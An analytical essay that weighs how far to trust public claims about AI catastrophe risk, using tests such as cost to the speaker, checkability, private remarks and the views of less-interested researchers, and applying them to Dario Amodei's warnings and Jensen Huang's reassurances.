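Consistency can also be a sign of stubbornness. A person who never changes his mind, or who has stopped looking at the evidence, easily passes a test of consistency.

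### Whether anyone can check the claim

A speaker who predicts when and how AI will cause damage, and how much, risks being visibly wrong. Saying "AI could be very dangerous" avoids that risk because the statement is compatible with any future.

Warnings are harder to score than most forecasts because people may act on them. If an engineer says that a bridge will fall within a year and the city repairs it, the bridge stays up and the engineer looks like an alarmist. Reassurance can look right even when the danger was real, because an unlikely disaster usually doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true risk of catastrophe by 2030 is 0% and that it is 10%. If none has happened by then, she should think it about 53% likely that the risk was zero, up from 50%.

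Promises are easier to check than forecasts. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised in September. He also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". That promise is much harder to hold him to, because he didn't say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

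### What the speaker says in private

Someone who makes a public claim for strategic reasons has little reason to repeat it among friends. Coxon made this argument in his resignation thread, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers word their press statements to sound sensible, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the public warnings understate what these people believe, the opposite of what one would expect from a marketing campaign.

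Outsiders can't verify private conversations, and this account comes from a man who wants people to be alarmed. Private remarks aren't always candid either. At a company where most people worry about AI, a junior researcher may exaggerate his fear to fit in, and a salesman at a chip company may hide his. Emails and diaries like those from *Musk v. OpenAI* are better evidence than remembered conversations, but few become public.

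### What researchers with less at stake think

A claim is more credible if people who gain nothing from it agree. Surveys of AI researchers come closest to testing this, because most respondents don't run labs or own large stakes in them.

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Katja Grace and her colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they invited. They asked 1,321 of the respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

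*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that 38% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of power was at least 10%, double the year before, if the questions were close enough to compare.

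In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could support this policy out of concern about jobs or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 responded, which leaves a lot of room for error. The share of all invited researchers who have the same worry as the 38% could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents share it, to 91%, if all of them do. The true figure is presumably far from both extremes, but worried people may well be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI.

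The study of the Harvard event gives some idea of how strong this kind of self-selection can be. Before the event, which was about existential risk, the audience's median estimate was in the 40% to 60% range, around ten times the researchers' median. The study notes that other things differed too, including the wording of the question and the date.

AI Impacts, which runs the researcher surveys, says in its *FAQ* that it has experimented with how much to pay people to get more responses. It also tests questions by asking people to think aloud as they answer. Earlier surveys had shown that seemingly unimportant wording changes affect the results, so the group asks about several topics in more than one way. This is careful work, though AI Impacts has depended largely on donors who worry about AI.

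People with less at stake may also know less about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps people become worried when they learn the arguments, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn them. A survey taken at one time can't separate these two explanations.

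Skilled forecasters from outside the field have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent records at predicting world events gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the participating AI experts gave a median of 3%. The forecasters had very little to gain from either answer, but they gave theirs before ChatGPT came out, and a good record on elections and wars may not mean they can predict something that has never happened.

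People with less at stake give estimates of the danger that differ by a factor of more than ten. Most of the researchers surveyed think the danger is too large to ignore, which makes it hard to argue that executives invented it. But no one can tell from their answers whether 1% or 25% is closer to the truth.

### People who leave

Former employees know more than most academics and have less to gain than their old colleagues, so their warnings avoid some of these difficulties. But newspapers report only the departures that come with a warning. An engineer who leaves Anthropic because she thinks AI risk is overblown takes another job without making the news. Nobody knows how many people like her there are for each one who leaves and gives a warning, as Coxon and Kokotajlo did.

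Silence among former staff isn't good evidence that they aren't worried, either, since some of them signed confidentiality agreements. A confidential survey of everyone who left a frontier lab in a given year, whatever their reason, would help.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

The largest group of insiders to speak publicly did so while still employed. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

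The AI staff who signed asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option available in case it was needed later. An employee could therefore sign while thinking that a slowdown would probably never be necessary.

Signing also carried little risk for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose employers backed the letter, and some may have felt awkward about refusing. The signatories included Amodei, two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. These names will do little to reassure anyone who suspects the heads of the labs of exaggerating.

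The letter's 1,134 signatures might count as only five or ten independent opinions, or even two or three, because the signatories work in the same few buildings, read the same internal reports and talk to one another.

The most interesting signatory is probably Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Given Zuckerberg's complaint about doom, Zhao had no obvious reason to think signing would please his employer. In a comment, he wrote that labs were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this would lead to unprecedented risks. His signature is stronger evidence than dozens from Anthropic because he had an incentive not to sign.

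The letter is strong evidence that worry is common among these companies' technical staff, not just in their communications departments. But the signatories didn't estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so the letter is weak evidence about how likely one is.

### Researchers, campaigners and critics

People without shares still have careers, reputations and funding to protect. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes close ties between some safety research organisations and the labs they study. Many of these organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the labs' models for free in their research, and take money from funders whose main concern is existential risk. Anthropic has suggested METR as one possible outside evaluator, but sceptics in the industry point to METR's financial and personal ties to the company.

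METR is unusual in having conflicting incentives. It has a reason to sound alarmed, because its work matters more if AI is dangerous, but it also depends on the labs for access and so has a reason to be polite to them. Its finding that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration is consistent with the first incentive but goes against the second.

Kokotajlo's refusal shows that he was sincere in 2024, but his forecasting work today would lose much of its importance if he were wrong. A professor known for calling AI overhyped also has a stake in being right, as does a campaigner against biased algorithms who competes for the same grants as people who warn of extinction. Venture capitalists such as Sacks and Bill Gurley, who argue that a slowdown would preserve the leading labs' advantage, have investments at stake.

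A $60,000 salary and a $170 billion shareholding are not equal stakes, but the experiments on loyalty suggest that bias doesn't grow in proportion to money, so a small stake doesn't necessarily mean a small bias. The fair approach is to discount what each person says when it serves their own interest. If a campaigner who has warned about AI for ten years says a new model is safe, that is much stronger evidence than the same claim from the company that made it.

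### Huang's reassurance and Amodei's warning

Huang says there is no chance of the world ending by 2030, while Amodei says AI is improving too fast for safety work to keep up and could soon do catastrophic damage.

| Test | Huang's reassurance | Amodei's warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to the speaker | None, and it helps to sell chips | Unclear, because he may gain or lose by it |
| Consistency when the stake changes | Inconclusive, because his stake has always favoured the same view | Good on the danger, inconclusive on his remedies |
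| Specific and checkable | Has a date, but survival until 2030 would prove little | Has a date and a mechanism, but a slowdown could spoil the check |
| Private against public | Inconclusive, with little private evidence | Fairly good, but mostly second-hand |
| Agreement of people with less at stake | Partial: few expect the end by 2030, but many see more than zero risk | Good on the existence of danger, weak on its size |

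Huang's reassurance does worst on cost, since it is close to the third row of the table of invented numbers, where the estimate hardly changes. He may still be sincere. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, said that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). An optimist and a cynic in his job would both offer this reassurance, so it is very weak evidence about either Huang or AI.

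His consistency doesn't help much, for the same reason. He told Axios (2026) in July that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", so he wasn't just reacting to Amodei's essay. But he has sometimes sounded less certain. TechSpot reported that in an earlier interview he said nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives, and didn't directly answer when asked about Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that it destroys humanity. Those remarks are compatible with a 0% chance by 2030, but they would be unexpected from someone who thinks the whole idea is nonsense.

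In the surveys, the researchers' 5% estimate had no deadline and the forecasters' 0.38% covered the whole century, so a figure very close to zero for the next few years isn't absurd. But no science supports Huang's certainty that the risk is exactly zero, even though he complained that the warnings weren't grounded in science.

For Amodei, the difficulty is at the top of the table, because outsiders disagree about whether warning costs him money. His company's shares rose when he announced a delay, but its quarrels with the Trump administration have been expensive. He wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but he is an interested party. A listener who can't tell whether he gains or loses money by warning should raise her estimate only modestly, as in the case where 30% became 44%.

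He does better on consistency, because he feared an AI arms race before he owned any part of Anthropic, and his estimate of the danger hardly changed as the company's value grew. But his views on how fast Anthropic should go changed in the direction that suited the company.

The deadline for his forecast about the internet falls between March and September 2027. If a swarm of agents causes enormous damage by then, he will have been right. If nothing happens, he could say that the labs' new precautions worked, or that he had written only that a swarm "could be capable" of such damage. The forecast is more specific than Huang's but not much easier to refute. Evaluators could check it by testing, in a sealed network, whether the best models of mid-2027 can build and keep control of a large botnet.

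The private evidence mostly favours Amodei. Coxon had just resigned in protest and had no wish to flatter Anthropic's leaders, yet he vouched for the sincerity of the people building AI. Olson reported a similarly useful concession from an opponent, Gavin Baker, a technology investor who doesn't want "a few humans in control of intelligence". Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, even though the proposals would be good for Amodei's company in the long run.

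Comparing Amodei's estimate with other people's doesn't settle how large the danger is. His estimate of 10% to 25% is well above the researchers' median in 2023, though the bottom of his range is close to what they said a year later. A senior Anthropic researcher also put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*), but that isn't independent support because the researcher works for Amodei.

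The tests are more useful for judging single statements than for judging the two men. In the November essay, Amodei wrote of AI's risks that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Anthropic's business depends on that reassurance, so it deserves the same discount as Huang's 0%. Lifland, who has no AI company to defend, disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

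Huang's remark about shutting down labs that can't contain their experiments was the closest he came that autumn to a statement against interest, since those labs are among the biggest users of his chips. It deserves more weight than his 0% figure, but it may never cost him a sale, because the labs themselves would judge whether their experiments are under control.
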